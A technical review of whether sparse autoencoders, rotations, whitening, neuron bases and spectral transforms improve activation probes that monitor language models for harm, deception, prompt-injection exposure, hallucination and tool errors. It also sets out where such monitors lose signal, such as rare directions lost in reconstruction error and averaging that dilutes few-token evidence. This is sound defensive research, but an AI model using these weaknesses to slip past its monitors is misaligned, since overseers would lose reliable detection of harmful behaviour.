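In 2011, Rigamonti, Brown and Lepetit's *Are Sparse Representations Really Relevant for Image Classification?* examined whether the codes need to be sparse at all, which Coates and Ng did not test. Their system applies each atom as a filter at every position in the image. It can use the inner products directly or run a further optimisation that makes the code sparse. The filters were learned with a sparsity penalty, designed by hand, or random.

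A longer study, *On the Relevance of Sparsity for Image Classification* (Rigamonti, Lepetit and colleagues, 2014), extended these tests, and its appendices give exact recognition rates. The rates below are for CIFAR-10 images reduced to 16 × 16 grey pixels. The last column shows the best rate from 19 strengths of the sparsity penalty, and choosing the best slightly favours sparse codes.

| Filters | Inner products only (%) | Best sparse code (%) |
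|---|---|---|
| Learned with a sparsity penalty | 67.16 | 67.39 |
| Learned without the penalty | 55.08 | 56.83 |
| Designed by hand, whitened | 66.18 | 66.45 |
| Designed by hand, not whitened | 55.52 | 53.79 |
| Random | 58.13 | 60.17 |

Sparsity helped when learning the filters. Filters learned without a sparsity penalty did worse than random ones, and a penalty that was too strong did similar damage. Once the system had good filters, making the codes sparse added only about a quarter of a percentage point, and making them very sparse lowered the score. The learned filters still scored 65.70% when 29% of the code's entries were active, but only 54.81% when 7.5% were.

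When the system whitened the data, the hand-designed filters came within a point of the learned ones. Without whitening, they lost more than ten points. In the earlier example of two neighbouring pixels with a correlation of 0.95, whitening amplifies the difference between the pixels about six times as much as their sum, which brings out edges that overall brightness would otherwise obscure. Much of the benefit of adapting to the data therefore came from whitening, a simple step that requires estimating only the data's covariance.

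Sparse codes did help when Rigamonti and colleagues added strong random noise to full-size images, raising the recognition rate from 60.30% to 63.54%. This fits the success of sparse codes in denoising. When the researchers instead drew a random line across each image, sparse codes lowered the rate from 48.53% to 47.00%, because the codes mostly described the line. Irrelevant content in an activation is also structured, so it may be more like the line than like random noise.

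These results seem to conflict with those of Coates and Ng, whose system needed a threshold. When Rigamonti and colleagues reran that system's code with the threshold set to zero, accuracy fell from 78.18% to 75.80%. They traced the disagreement to Coates and Ng's overlapping patches, which produce redundant codes, so a threshold helps by removing weak responses. Thresholding gave no benefit with grey patches that didn't overlap. An overcomplete dictionary for activations also produces redundant inner products, so a threshold might help there too, but this needs to be tested.

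### Feature vectors instead of pixels

An activation, unlike a patch of pixels, is the output of earlier processing. Some of the image experiments also started from processed vectors. SIFT, a hand-designed method, describes a small area of an image with 128 numbers that record the directions in which its brightness changes. Working at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Ji, Theiler and colleagues compared dictionaries of 1,024 atoms for such vectors in *Decoupling sparse coding of SIFT descriptors for large-scale visual recognition*. They used photographs from 14 ImageNet categories.

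The best encoder tested was a form of sparse coding. With it, a dictionary trained by K-SVD scored 70.21%, and an untrained dictionary of randomly sampled SIFT vectors scored 70.36%. Two other trained dictionaries scored just under 70%. With greedy codes of ten atoms, all four dictionaries scored lower, but the trained ones were two to three points ahead of the untrained one. This matches the pattern on CIFAR-10 and is relevant to Top-k SAEs, which also keep a limited number of atoms.

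The greedy codes are further evidence against judging a code by its reconstruction error. Allowing 100 atoms instead of 10 can only make a greedy reconstruction more accurate, but it reduced K-SVD's score from 65.36% to 54.34%.

Coates and Ng also used SIFT vectors on Caltech 101, a set of 101 image categories, with only 30 labelled images per category. With sparse coding as the encoder, sampled and trained atoms both scored 72.6%, and noise scored 67.2%. With the soft threshold, which takes less compute, the dictionary trained by sparse coding scored 67.7%, noise 66.6% and the sampled dictionary only 64.3%. So when labels were few, training the dictionary could partly make up for a weaker encoder, but it was unnecessary with the better one.

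### Dictionaries trained with labels

In all these comparisons, the dictionaries were trained without labels. Mairal and colleagues trained them for the classification task itself. Write α(x, D) for the sparse code of an image x with dictionary D, and let the label y be 1 or −1. Their method then chooses D and the classifier's weights w together, to minimise the average of

log(1 + exp(−y w·α(x, D)))

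plus a small penalty on large weights. This loss is small when the classifier gives the right answer with confidence. Reconstruction still determines the code for a given dictionary, but the atoms now move in whichever direction reduces classification errors.

They tested it on two collections of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS, with a separate dictionary for each digit. The table gives the percentage of test digits misclassified.

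| Atoms per dictionary | MNIST, trained without labels | MNIST, trained with labels | USPS, trained without labels | USPS, trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.27 | 0.96 | 8.02 | 3.64 |
| 100 | 3.92 | 0.73 | 6.03 | 3.09 |
| 300 | 2.36 | 0.54 | 4.58 | 2.84 |

Training 300 atoms with labels instead of without them cut errors by 77% on MNIST and 38% on USPS. Fifty atoms trained with labels did better than 300 trained without them. So the choice of atoms can matter a great deal, but squared error is a poor guide to which atoms a classifier needs.

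*Supervised Dictionary Learning* (Mairal, Bach and colleagues, 2008) reports MNIST results for an earlier version of the method. A linear classifier on codes from a reconstructive dictionary had an error of 4.33%, which fell to 1.05% when the dictionary was trained with labels. A standard nonlinear classifier that worked directly on the pixels had an error of 1.4%, so the reconstructive dictionary was much worse than no dictionary, and the one trained with labels was only slightly better.

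The gain also depended on the number of labels. In a test on patches from two textures, Mairal and colleagues used a more flexible classifier that combines the code with the pixels. With 300 labelled patches, the reconstructive dictionary and the one trained with labels both had an error of 26.34%. With 30,000, the error was 18.99% for the reconstructive dictionary and 14.26% for the one trained with labels. The two dictionaries looked much alike, so inspecting their atoms would not have revealed which was better.

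*Task-Driven Dictionary Learning based on Convolutional Neural Network Features*, by Tirer and Giryes, applies the approach to features computed by a neural network, which brings it closer to activation monitoring. But it gives up the SAE's advantage of training without labels, and anyone with enough labels to train the dictionary could also use them to train a probe directly.

### From patches to activations

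The finding that reconstruction error does not predict detection is the most likely to carry over to model activations, because it follows from the training goal rather than from anything specific to images. The near-tie between trained and sampled atoms is less certain to hold. Coates and Ng used about 15 atoms per dimension for patches with 108 dimensions, and they expected training to matter more for smaller dictionaries. Matching that ratio for an activation of 4,096 numbers would require about 61,000 atoms. Even that many might cover the space less well, since the number needed can grow exponentially with dimension.

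CIFAR-10 also has plentiful labels, with 5,000 training images in each category, whereas a monitor's developers may have only a few hundred examples of real misuse. On STL-10, a benchmark with few labelled images, Coates and Ng scored 59.0% with sparse coding and 54.9% with the soft threshold, using the same dictionary for both. The two encoders had been about equal with the full set of CIFAR-10 labels. Developers with few labels therefore have more reason to test a sparse code, even if its atoms are untrained.

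The image systems also averaged their codes over hundreds of patches, which works well when the evidence is spread across a picture. But evidence of deception may be confined to a few tokens, and averaging could make it hard to detect.

Finally, these systems were shallow, with a single layer of atoms between the pixels and the classifier. They depended on the encoder for nonlinear processing. When Rigamonti and colleagues removed the nonlinear step between the filters and the averaging, accuracy fell from 67.16% to 35.61%. A language model's activations have already passed through many nonlinear layers, and a linear probe can often read a concept from them directly. An encoder may therefore help much less with activations than it did with pixels.

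## Choosing the candidates: when a change of basis can alter a detector

Some changes of basis cannot affect a linear probe. A short calculation identifies them and shows what a learned dictionary must do differently to improve detection.

### Why rotation changes nothing

A rotation turns every activation about the origin without changing lengths or angles. A matrix R is a rotation or a reflection if RᵀR is the identity matrix, and mathematicians then call it orthogonal. If the probe's weights turn along with the activation, the score stays the same:

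(Rw)·(Rh) = wᵀRᵀRh = w·h

For example, let R have the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). It takes the activation (2, 1) to (2, −1) and the weights (0.4, 0.2) to (0.4, −0.2). The score is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 before and after the change of basis.

Training might still settle on different weights after the rotation. A common way to train a probe is logistic regression with a squared (L2) penalty, which minimises the average of

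log(1 + exp(−y(w·h + β)))

plus λ‖w‖², where y is 1 for harmful examples and −1 for harmless ones. The first part depends on w only through the scores, and the penalty depends only on the length of w. So any weights w for the original activations have a counterpart Rw for the rotated ones, with exactly the same loss. There is only one minimum, so the best weights correspond too, and the fitted detector gives every activation the same score as before. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proves this and lists other methods with the same property, including support vector machines with the usual kernels. The difference of two averages has it as well, because the averages rotate with the data.

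The normalised cosine transform across an activation's coordinates is a fixed basis, and the full set of principal components is a learned one. Both are orthogonal matrices, so neither can change the AUROC of an L2 probe.

The argument assumes that training reaches the minimum. Adam, the usual training algorithm for neural networks, adjusts the step size of each weight separately, so its path depends on the basis. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports a matrix-fitting test in which a rotation changed Adam's fitted matrix by about a third of its size, while the result of plain gradient descent stayed the same up to rounding. An L2 probe has a single best solution, so Adam should reach the same detector with or without a rotation if it runs for long enough, but it may not if training stops after a few passes through the data.

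### What makes the basis matter

An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, breaks the equivalence. Suppose the training data are one harmful activation, (2, 1), and one harmless one, (−2, −1). For simplicity, suppose also that the detector has no offset and must score them exactly 1 and −1. Its weights must then satisfy 2w₁ + w₂ = 1, and training chooses those with the smallest penalty. The table shows the resulting weights before and after the rotation R, and the scores for a new activation.

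| | Original coordinates | Rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful training example | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Weights with the L2 penalty | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.4, −0.2) |
| Weights with the L1 penalty | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| New activation | (1, −1) | (−0.2, −1.4) |
| Its score with the L2 penalty | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Its score with the L1 penalty | 0.5 | −0.1 |

With an alarm threshold of zero, the L1 detector flags the new activation in the original coordinates but not in the rotated ones. The L1 penalty tends to put all the weight on one coordinate, and the rotation changes what that coordinate measures.

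This preference helps if the concept lies along a few coordinates. Ng proves that, with an L1 penalty, the number of labelled examples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant coordinates. For any method that ignores rotations, that number grows at least linearly in the worst case, even if a single coordinate determines the label. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) explains that such a method has to treat all directions equally, so it spreads its learning over many irrelevant ones. In Ng's simulations with 100 training examples and one relevant coordinate, the L1 detector still had a very low error with 1,000 coordinates, while the L2 detector's error rapidly approached 50%, no better than guessing.

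Monitors often have few labelled examples and thousands of coordinates, so the difference could be large. This difference is also the best theoretical argument for an SAE, which tries to supply a basis in which each concept uses few coordinates. But Ng's result describes a worst case. Ng notes that support vector machines cope well with many dimensions when the margin between the classes is wide relative to the spread of the data. Many concepts in activations may have such a margin, since simple linear probes often detect them.

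Rescaling each coordinate also makes the basis matter. Many researchers routinely divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before training. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) does this for a probe that detects instructions an attacker has hidden in material an AI agent reads. Rescaling doesn't change the two neighbouring pixels in the earlier example, because both already have variance 1. But if we first rotate them to their sum and difference, rescaling whitens the data and greatly enlarges the difference relative to the sum. An L2 probe can then use the difference with much smaller weights, so the penalty for using it is smaller.

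Thresholds on individual coordinates have a similar effect. An alarm that goes off when any coordinate exceeds 4.5 does not go off for the activation (3, 4), but it does after R maps that activation to (5, 0).

Averaging activations over tokens gives the same result whether the rotation R is applied before or after, but the order matters when pooling takes the largest value of each coordinate. For example, two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the coordinate-wise maximum (1, 1), which R turns into (1.4, −0.2). If R is applied first, the activations become (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and their coordinate-wise maximum is (0.8, 0.6).

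Whether to pool can matter far more than which basis to use. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's reasoning whether its final answer would be harmful. Across seven models and four kinds of training data, probes on the last token had an average AUROC of 0.72. Average pooling raised this to 0.913 and max pooling to 0.925. Their probes apply max pooling to coordinates learned by a small network, so training can adapt the basis to the pooling.

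### What an SAE encoder adds

People on AI safety forums have argued that SAE probes start at a disadvantage because an SAE's code loses some of the information in the activation and its encoder is almost linear. If so, a linear classifier on the latents could learn only a subset of what a linear probe on the activation can learn.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes existing sparse autoencoder (SAE) encoders as near-linear, and says their only nonlinearity comes from the step that makes the code sparse. While the same latents stay active, the code changes linearly with the activation, and so does the score of a linear classifier on the code. But different activations switch on different latents, and the linear function changes when the set of active latents does. *SplInterp* (2025) therefore analyses SAEs as splines, which here means functions made of linear pieces.

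The pieces allow an SAE probe to do things that no linear probe can. Suppose one direction in the activation runs from extreme hostility at −2, through normal conversation at 0, to extreme flattery at 2, and a monitor should flag both extremes. A linear score at 0 is always halfway between the scores at −2 and 2, so if both extremes exceed the threshold, normal conversation does too. Now take an SAE with two latents for this direction:

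z₁ = ReLU(x − 1)

z₂ = ReLU(−x − 1)

The sum z₁ + z₂ is 1 at both extremes and 0 in the middle, so a linear classifier on the latents separates the extremes from the middle with a threshold of 0.5.

The reverse limitation also exists. With the reconstruction ĥ = Dz, a linear probe's score splits into two parts:

w·h = (Dᵀw)·z + w·(h − ĥ)

The first part is a linear function of the latents, so an SAE probe can copy it. The second depends on what the code leaves out, and in general an SAE probe can't recover it. If the reconstruction were perfect, SAE probes could express everything that linear probes can, and more. When the reconstruction is imperfect, each kind of probe can express functions that the other can't, so the forum argument fails as a general claim. An SAE probe restricted to a few latents can express fewer functions.

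Greater flexibility does not guarantee better detection, because the labelled examples still have to determine the weights. A small neural network on the raw activation can flag both extremes without an SAE, and random directions with thresholds also produce linear pieces. Training an SAE's dictionary is worthwhile only if it puts the thresholds in more useful places.

### Fixed directions for activations

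The coordinates of the residual stream are the fixed basis that takes the least compute to use, but the model's design gives no reason to prefer them. *ARO* (2026) explains that in a common kind of transformer, rotating the residual stream together with all the matrices that read from it or write to it leaves the model's output exactly the same. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that separately trained models with the same architecture differ by roughly such a rotation. If so, a detector built for coordinate 512 of one model would generally be useless for coordinate 512 of another.

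Training may still favour single coordinates, since Adam treats them separately. *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) builds detectors from the signs of residual coordinates. For each concept, it selects the coordinates whose sign tends to differ between words for that concept and the rest of the vocabulary. A word's score is the share of these coordinates that have the expected sign. On Gemma 3 4B, the detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.990 on held-out words across 153 concepts, compared with 0.971 for the best single SAE latent.

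One comparison was between an SAE and a dictionary of sign patterns taken from the model's output weights without any training. On four sets of documents, a classifier using one feature was right 89.1% of the time with the SAE and 83.7% with the signs. With 50 features, both were right about 94.5% of the time. In a test on toxic text across eight models, a count of signs, fitted with labels, reached a peak AUROC of 0.90–0.93, while a linear probe on the full activations reached 0.91–0.95.

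This makes signs a serious baseline, but it doesn't show that the coordinates are special. In a randomly rotated basis, two vectors at an angle θ would still agree in sign on an expected share 1 − θ/π of the coordinates, which is two thirds at 60 degrees. Similar activations would therefore still have similar signs, and a sign detector might work almost as well. Repeating the test after a random rotation would show whether the original coordinates are special.

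Neurons inside an MLP are better candidates, because they form a privileged basis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest set of units that reproduces a behaviour when all the others stay at their average values. For subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, this took about 100 times fewer units with the neurons inside the MLPs than with the coordinates of the MLPs' output. With a better method of ranking the units, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, which closed the gap with SAE latents.

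Some latents in learned dictionaries may duplicate neurons. Transcoders are similar to SAEs but learn to imitate an MLP, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) identifies transcoder latents whose directions and activations closely match those of a single neuron. A developer who wants those latents could use the neurons directly.

Principal components must be fitted to data, but a standard calculation does this without iterative training. Using all of them only rotates the data, so they alter an L2 probe only if the developer rescales them or drops some. Dropping the components with the least variance leaves fewer weights to fit, which can help when labels are scarce. But it can also remove the warning, as in the earlier example with English and French text.

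Random directions can be chosen without data. A random orthogonal basis is just another rotation, and a smaller random set loses information. A larger random set with thresholds gives a classifier new nonlinear features, so it is a useful control for an SAE with a learned dictionary, as is an SAE with a frozen random dictionary.

### Cosine waves over tokens and layers

A cosine transform across coordinates can't help an L2 probe. It is unlikely to help other detectors either, because the coordinates have no natural order. If you shuffled a model's residual coordinates, along with the matching rows and columns of its weights, the model would produce the same text, but the coordinates would have different neighbours and every cosine coefficient except the constant one would change.

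Tokens do have a meaningful order. The topic of a text usually lasts for many tokens, while the part of speech changes from word to word. For a coordinate with the values x₀ to x_{N−1} over N tokens, the cosine transform computes

f_k = Σ x_n cos(πk(n + ½)/N)

A small k measures slow changes, and a large k measures fast ones. With k = 0, the cosine is always 1 and f₀ is N times the average, so a probe with average pooling already uses the lowest frequency. The full transform over tokens is again a rotation, now of all the token activations together, so it can help an L2 probe only if the detector then keeps some frequencies and discards others.

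*Language Through a Prism* (Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman, 2020) filtered each coordinate of the activations of BERT, an early language model, by frequency across the tokens. It then transformed the result back and trained a classifier on each token's filtered vector. Keeping only the slowest changes gave substantially better topic classification than the original activations. For identifying parts of speech, the fastest changes were the best band, but they still did worse than the original activations. Much of the gain on topics probably came from context, since the slow filter gives every token something close to the average over the whole text, so average pooling might have done as well.

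They then retrained BERT with different groups of coordinates restricted to different frequencies. Topic accuracy rose from 32.2% to 51.0%, while part-of-speech accuracy fell from 95.9% to 94.4%. Someone monitoring another developer's finished model can't retrain it this way.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues instead recorded their probe's score at every token and trained a second classifier on features of this series, such as its trend, peaks and fluctuations. Where the original probe was weakest, the second classifier raised the AUROC by 21.7 points on average (on a scale of 0 to 100). Part of such a gain can come from correcting a score that tends to rank examples in the wrong order. On one model and test set, the AUROC rose from 30.7 to 80.2, but reversing the original score would have given 69.3. On another model, where the original probe reached 87.5, the second classifier scored 86.3.

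Layers have an order too, because each takes the previous layer's output as its input. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hallucination Detection*, used this order to detect false answers. At each layer they recorded four vectors: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after each of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, this gives a series of 128 values for each coordinate. They applied a Fourier transform to each series, kept the size of the strongest component other than the constant one, and trained a neural network on these sizes using labelled answers. The table compares the network's AUROC, in percent, with that of the best of ten other methods on each set of questions.

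| Model | Questions | Best other method | Fourier detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | 81.3 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 73.4 | 92.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | SciQ | 76.6 | 94.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | NQ Open | 65.7 | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 71.4 | 81.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 80.2 | 86.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SciQ | 77.1 | 85.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | NQ Open | 62.7 | 80.7 |

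The gains are large, but the Fourier transform may not be the cause. Only two of the ten other methods, HaloScope and CCS, train a detector on activations, both without labels, according to *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025). The comparison therefore lacks an ordinary probe trained on the same labels. Li and colleagues did test a variant that replaces the Fourier step with the maximum of each coordinate over the series. It did worse, but a maximum is a crude substitute for a probe. The series also cycles through four kinds of vector, so if these typically differ in size, it will oscillate every four steps whatever the answer is.

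Another spectral detector has weaker support. *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Noël, 2025) treats tokens as points in a network and attention as the strength of the links between them. Its detector correctly classified 71 of 80 statements as factual or false (88.75%), compared with 60 (75%) for a method based on how predictable the text is. Thresholds were tuned separately for each subject area, and answering "factual" every time would have scored 62.5%. The detector also uses only a measure of how well the attention links connect the tokens, so it doesn't test a basis for activations.

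Sometimes a detector that uses the Fourier transform does not need it. *SpecDetect* (2025) applies the transform to the probabilities of successive tokens to recognise text that a language model wrote. The most robust feature was the total energy, the sum of the squared coefficients. Because the transform is a rotation up to a constant factor, this energy is proportional to the sum of the squared values before the transform, which can be computed directly.

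### Detecting tool errors from a few neurons

*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) gives the neuron basis a more practical test by training detectors for mistakes that AI agents make with tools such as search engines. "Misuse" here means error, not malicious use. An agent may call a tool when none is suitable, fail to call one it needs, or call the right tool with the wrong arguments.

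Ke and colleagues let six models from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families respond to each prompt several times and labelled the errors that occurred. They then selected the 3% of MLP neurons that contributed most to the residual stream in failed responses and the 3% that contributed most in correct ones, and trained an L1 probe on the combined set to predict the error. The detectors for unnecessary and omitted calls work before the model starts its response, while the detector for wrong arguments uses the generated call. They separately searched all the neurons for the smallest number that would suffice.

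| Error | AUROC across the six models | Neurons in the sparsest detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary call | 0.908–0.996 | 2–16 |
| Omitted call | 0.895–1.000 | 1–2 |
| Wrong arguments | 0.856–0.895 | about 128 |

The neurons also did slightly better than detectors that use the residual stream. On Qwen3-4B, the neurons' AUROC for unnecessary calls was 0.994, against 0.978 for a linear probe on the last token of the prompt. For wrong arguments it was 0.886, against 0.869 and 0.856 for two earlier methods. The detectors differ in where they read from the model as well as in their basis, so the basis may not explain the whole difference.

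The choice of neurons hardly mattered. Random sets with the same number of neurons from each layer scored within 0.011 of the selected ones. When Ke and colleagues refitted the probe with a different random seed, only 12% of the 100 most important neurons for unnecessary calls stayed the same. For omitted calls and wrong arguments, the figures were 36% and 61%. Many neurons evidently contain the same information, and an L1 penalty picks a few of them somewhat arbitrarily. The short list is good enough for an alarm but reveals little about what determines whether the model calls a tool. Changing the activations of the neurons with the largest weights affected the model's behaviour no more than the control interventions did.

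The results for unnecessary and omitted calls also come from relatively easy cases, because the researchers sampled eight responses to each prompt and kept only the prompts on which the model erred every time or never. For unnecessary calls by Qwen3-4B, this removed 22 of the 177 test prompts and left 36 failures. In real use, a monitor would also have to handle prompts on which the model sometimes errs.

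### Baselines for a fair comparison

An SAE probe differs from a linear probe in several ways at once, so if it beats a single baseline, there are several possible explanations. Telling them apart requires at least six baselines.

| Baseline | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| L2 probe on the raw activation, trained to convergence | A linear probe could detect the concept without a dictionary |
| L2 probe on the whitened activation | The gain came from rescaling |
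| L1 probe on MLP neurons from the same layer | The model already had a suitable sparse basis |
| L2 probe on the leading principal components | The gain came from fitting fewer weights |
| Random directions or sampled activations, with the SAE's dictionary size and sparsity | The gain came from many thresholds, not from training |
| Small neural network on the raw activation | Any nonlinear classifier would have done as well |

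The L2 probe on the raw activation also covers cosine waves, wavelets and every other orthogonal transform across coordinates, so those don't need separate tests. A detector that uses frequencies over tokens or layers also needs to be compared with a probe on the average over the same tokens or layers and a probe on the best single layer.

All the detectors should have the same labelled examples, the same tokens and the same tuning effort. Access to the same tokens is easy to overlook. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) points out that an earlier study reported an advantage for SAE probes that used many tokens, but compared them only with baselines that used a single token. In the experiments of Chrabąszcz and colleagues, that difference alone changed AUROC by about 20 points.

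## Measuring what the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE probe generally can't use the part of a safety signal that lies in the reconstruction error, h − ĥ. This part may be large even when explained variance is high, because explained variance averages the error over all tokens and directions, and a safety signal may involve very few of either.

### A rare direction

Suppose a model's activations have a total variance of 100, and one direction represents harm. The coordinate along this direction is about 2 on harmful tokens, which are 1 in 10,000, and about 0 on all others. The harm signal contributes about 2²/10,000 = 0.0004 to the variance, or 0.0004% of the total. A dictionary without an atom for this direction therefore has almost the same training loss as a dictionary with one.

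Training lowers the loss more by using the atom for another feature. Leaving out a harmless feature half as large, but active on 1 token in 1,000, adds 1²/1,000 = 0.001 to the loss, two and a half times as much as leaving out the harmful one. Even if the dictionary has a harm atom, the code may not include it. A Top-k SAE keeps only the k largest latent values on each token, and on the harmful token, latents for topic and grammar may have larger values than the harm latent.

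A direct probe has a much easier task. Harmful tokens score around 2 and harmless ones around 0. If the noise in the harm direction is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, that gap is four standard deviations and the AUROC is about 0.998. The signal's rarity doesn't hinder the probe's training, because the developer can use 500 harmful and 500 harmless examples.

SAEs may still capture some safety concepts. If harmful tokens made up 1% of the SAE's training data, they would contribute about 100 times as much to the variance. Developers can add harmful text, but only for kinds of harm they already know about, so they lose part of the advantage of training without labels.

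### Losing information or making it easier to read

Latents can't contain more information about harm than the activation does, because the encoder computes them from the activation alone. Any detector that uses the latents can also be applied to the activation by running the encoder first, so the best possible detector on the activation is at least as good as the best one on the latents.

Real detectors are rarely the best possible, so an SAE can still help by making information easier for them to extract, as the two thresholds did in the earlier example with hostility and flattery.

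Information is lost when the encoder gives the same code to activations that a monitor needs to tell apart. This normally happens at the step that makes the code sparse. Before that step, an encoder with more latents than the activation has dimensions usually computes enough inner products to recover the activation exactly. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) notes that keeping only 64 latents destroys some information, and therefore also tests probes on the values before this step. When the probes used the largest value of each latent over all tokens, they performed equally well on the values from before and after the step.

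### Explained variance can hide large errors

In many models, a single direction accounts for most of the variance because of massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that the first principal component held 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. The paper's SAEs reconstructed this component almost perfectly, which made the overall reconstruction score much better than the score for everything else.

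Suppose the component holds 99.9% of the variance. A dictionary that reproduces it exactly but misses a third of the remainder still explains about 99.97% of the total. This is close to what happened with Qwen 2.5 7B, where the SAE explained 99.96% of all variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. If w₁ is the component's share of the variance, then approximately

share missed outside the component = total share missed / (1 − w₁)

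Across the models in this comparison, the share missed outside the component was 12–33%.

The component also used up much of the code. In three of the models, about 63 of the 64 latents active on tokens with massive activations had directions partly along it. Delisle and Tan therefore removed the component before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This reduced the error outside the component by 33.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only by 0.8–4.9% for the other models.

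Better reconstruction barely affected detection. On four tasks, including sentiment and news topics, the average accuracy of probes on 20 latents changed by less than one percentage point in every model. The tasks involve common properties of text, so the result doesn't show whether better reconstruction would help detect a rare signal.

A released dictionary's score can depend heavily on which activations it covers, so this is worth checking. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the share missed outside the component was typically 2–5% higher than the total share missed. For Gemma Scope 2 it was about twice as high as the total, and for Qwen Scope about 99 times as high. Qwen Scope's developers had excluded extreme activations from training. When Delisle and Tan also excluded about 0.8% of activations from the test, the gap almost disappeared.

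Choosing a dictionary by explained variance can favour the wrong one. Whitening the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B before training cut the error outside the component by 39.4% but raised the total error by a factor of 2.4. High explained variance also doesn't guarantee that the atoms are the right ones. In a synthetic test by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

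### The structure of the error

If the reconstruction error were random noise, a monitor would lose little by ignoring it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that it has a great deal of structure. They used released SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and fitted a matrix B that predicts the error from the activation:

h − ĥ = Bh + n

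Bh is the linear part of the error, and n is the remaining nonlinear part. On activations not used for fitting, the linear part accounted for 15–72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, and often for about half. A linear prediction of the error's squared length accounted for 70–95% of the variance in that squared length.

Shrinkage explains only part of the linear error. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% too short, which would produce such an error, but the predicted error pointed in a substantially different direction from the activation. Engels and colleagues suggest that the SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. A harm direction in one of those subspaces would be largely missing from the code, though a linear probe on the activation could still detect it.

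In the middle layers, with the number of active latents held fixed, larger dictionaries reduced the linear part of the error, but the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. This agrees with earlier work at OpenAI. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues predicted reconstruction error from dictionary size much better when they included a constant term for the error that remains at any dictionary size.

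The SAE's fast encoder is not the main cause of the error. Engels and colleagues replaced it with a greedy search over the same atoms, which reduced the unexplained variance by only 3–5% and left the nonlinear part of the error almost unchanged. They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were harder to interpret. A larger dictionary may therefore find fewer new features in the nonlinear part than in the linear part.

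### Damage to the model's predictions

Another way to judge an SAE is to replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and measure how much worse the model predicts text. This gives more weight to errors that affect the model's output. When Gao and colleagues did this with an SAE of 16 million latents for GPT-4, the altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

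A common score for the same test made the SAE look nearly perfect. It compares the loss with the reconstruction, L_SAE, with the original loss L and the loss L₀ after setting the activation to zero:

loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

The GPT-4 SAE scored 98.2%. But zeroing the activation raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. For example, if the original loss is 2 nats and zeroing raises it to 12, a reconstruction with a loss of 2.2 scores 98%, even though it raises perplexity by 22%.

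Reconstructions from more recent SAEs still make a model's predictions measurably worse. In Delisle and Tan's tests, the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.089 nats for both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, or about 9% in perplexity. For Qwen 2.5 7B, removing the first component before training cut the increase from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. Engels and colleagues found that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error both worsen predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

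Dictionaries can rank differently on explained variance, prediction and detection. *ReSAE* (2026) removes a linearly predictable part of the activations before training. Its dictionaries explain less variance than ordinary dictionaries, but preserve predictions better when reconstructions replace the activations at several layers at once. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) divides activations into "live" and "quiet" directions. Discarding the quiet directions, even without an SAE, limited the loss recovered to 92–95%. But on Gemma 2 2B, probes on the live part alone were about as accurate as probes on the full activation at one layer, and slightly more accurate at another.

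### Certifying that predictions survive

A test on a sample of text might look better than the true average by luck. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, allow for this with a certificate, an upper limit on the original model's average loss that they calculate through the SAE. It holds with a chosen probability and is the sum of four terms:

- the loss with the reconstruction in place, using only latents that appeared in a separate calibration text
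- the average change in loss that the reconstruction causes
- the share of test cases that need a latent outside this set, multiplied by the largest possible change in loss
- a margin for sampling error, which shrinks as the test grows

For layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, with 10,000 test sequences, the sum in bits was

6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 + 0.749 = 7.919

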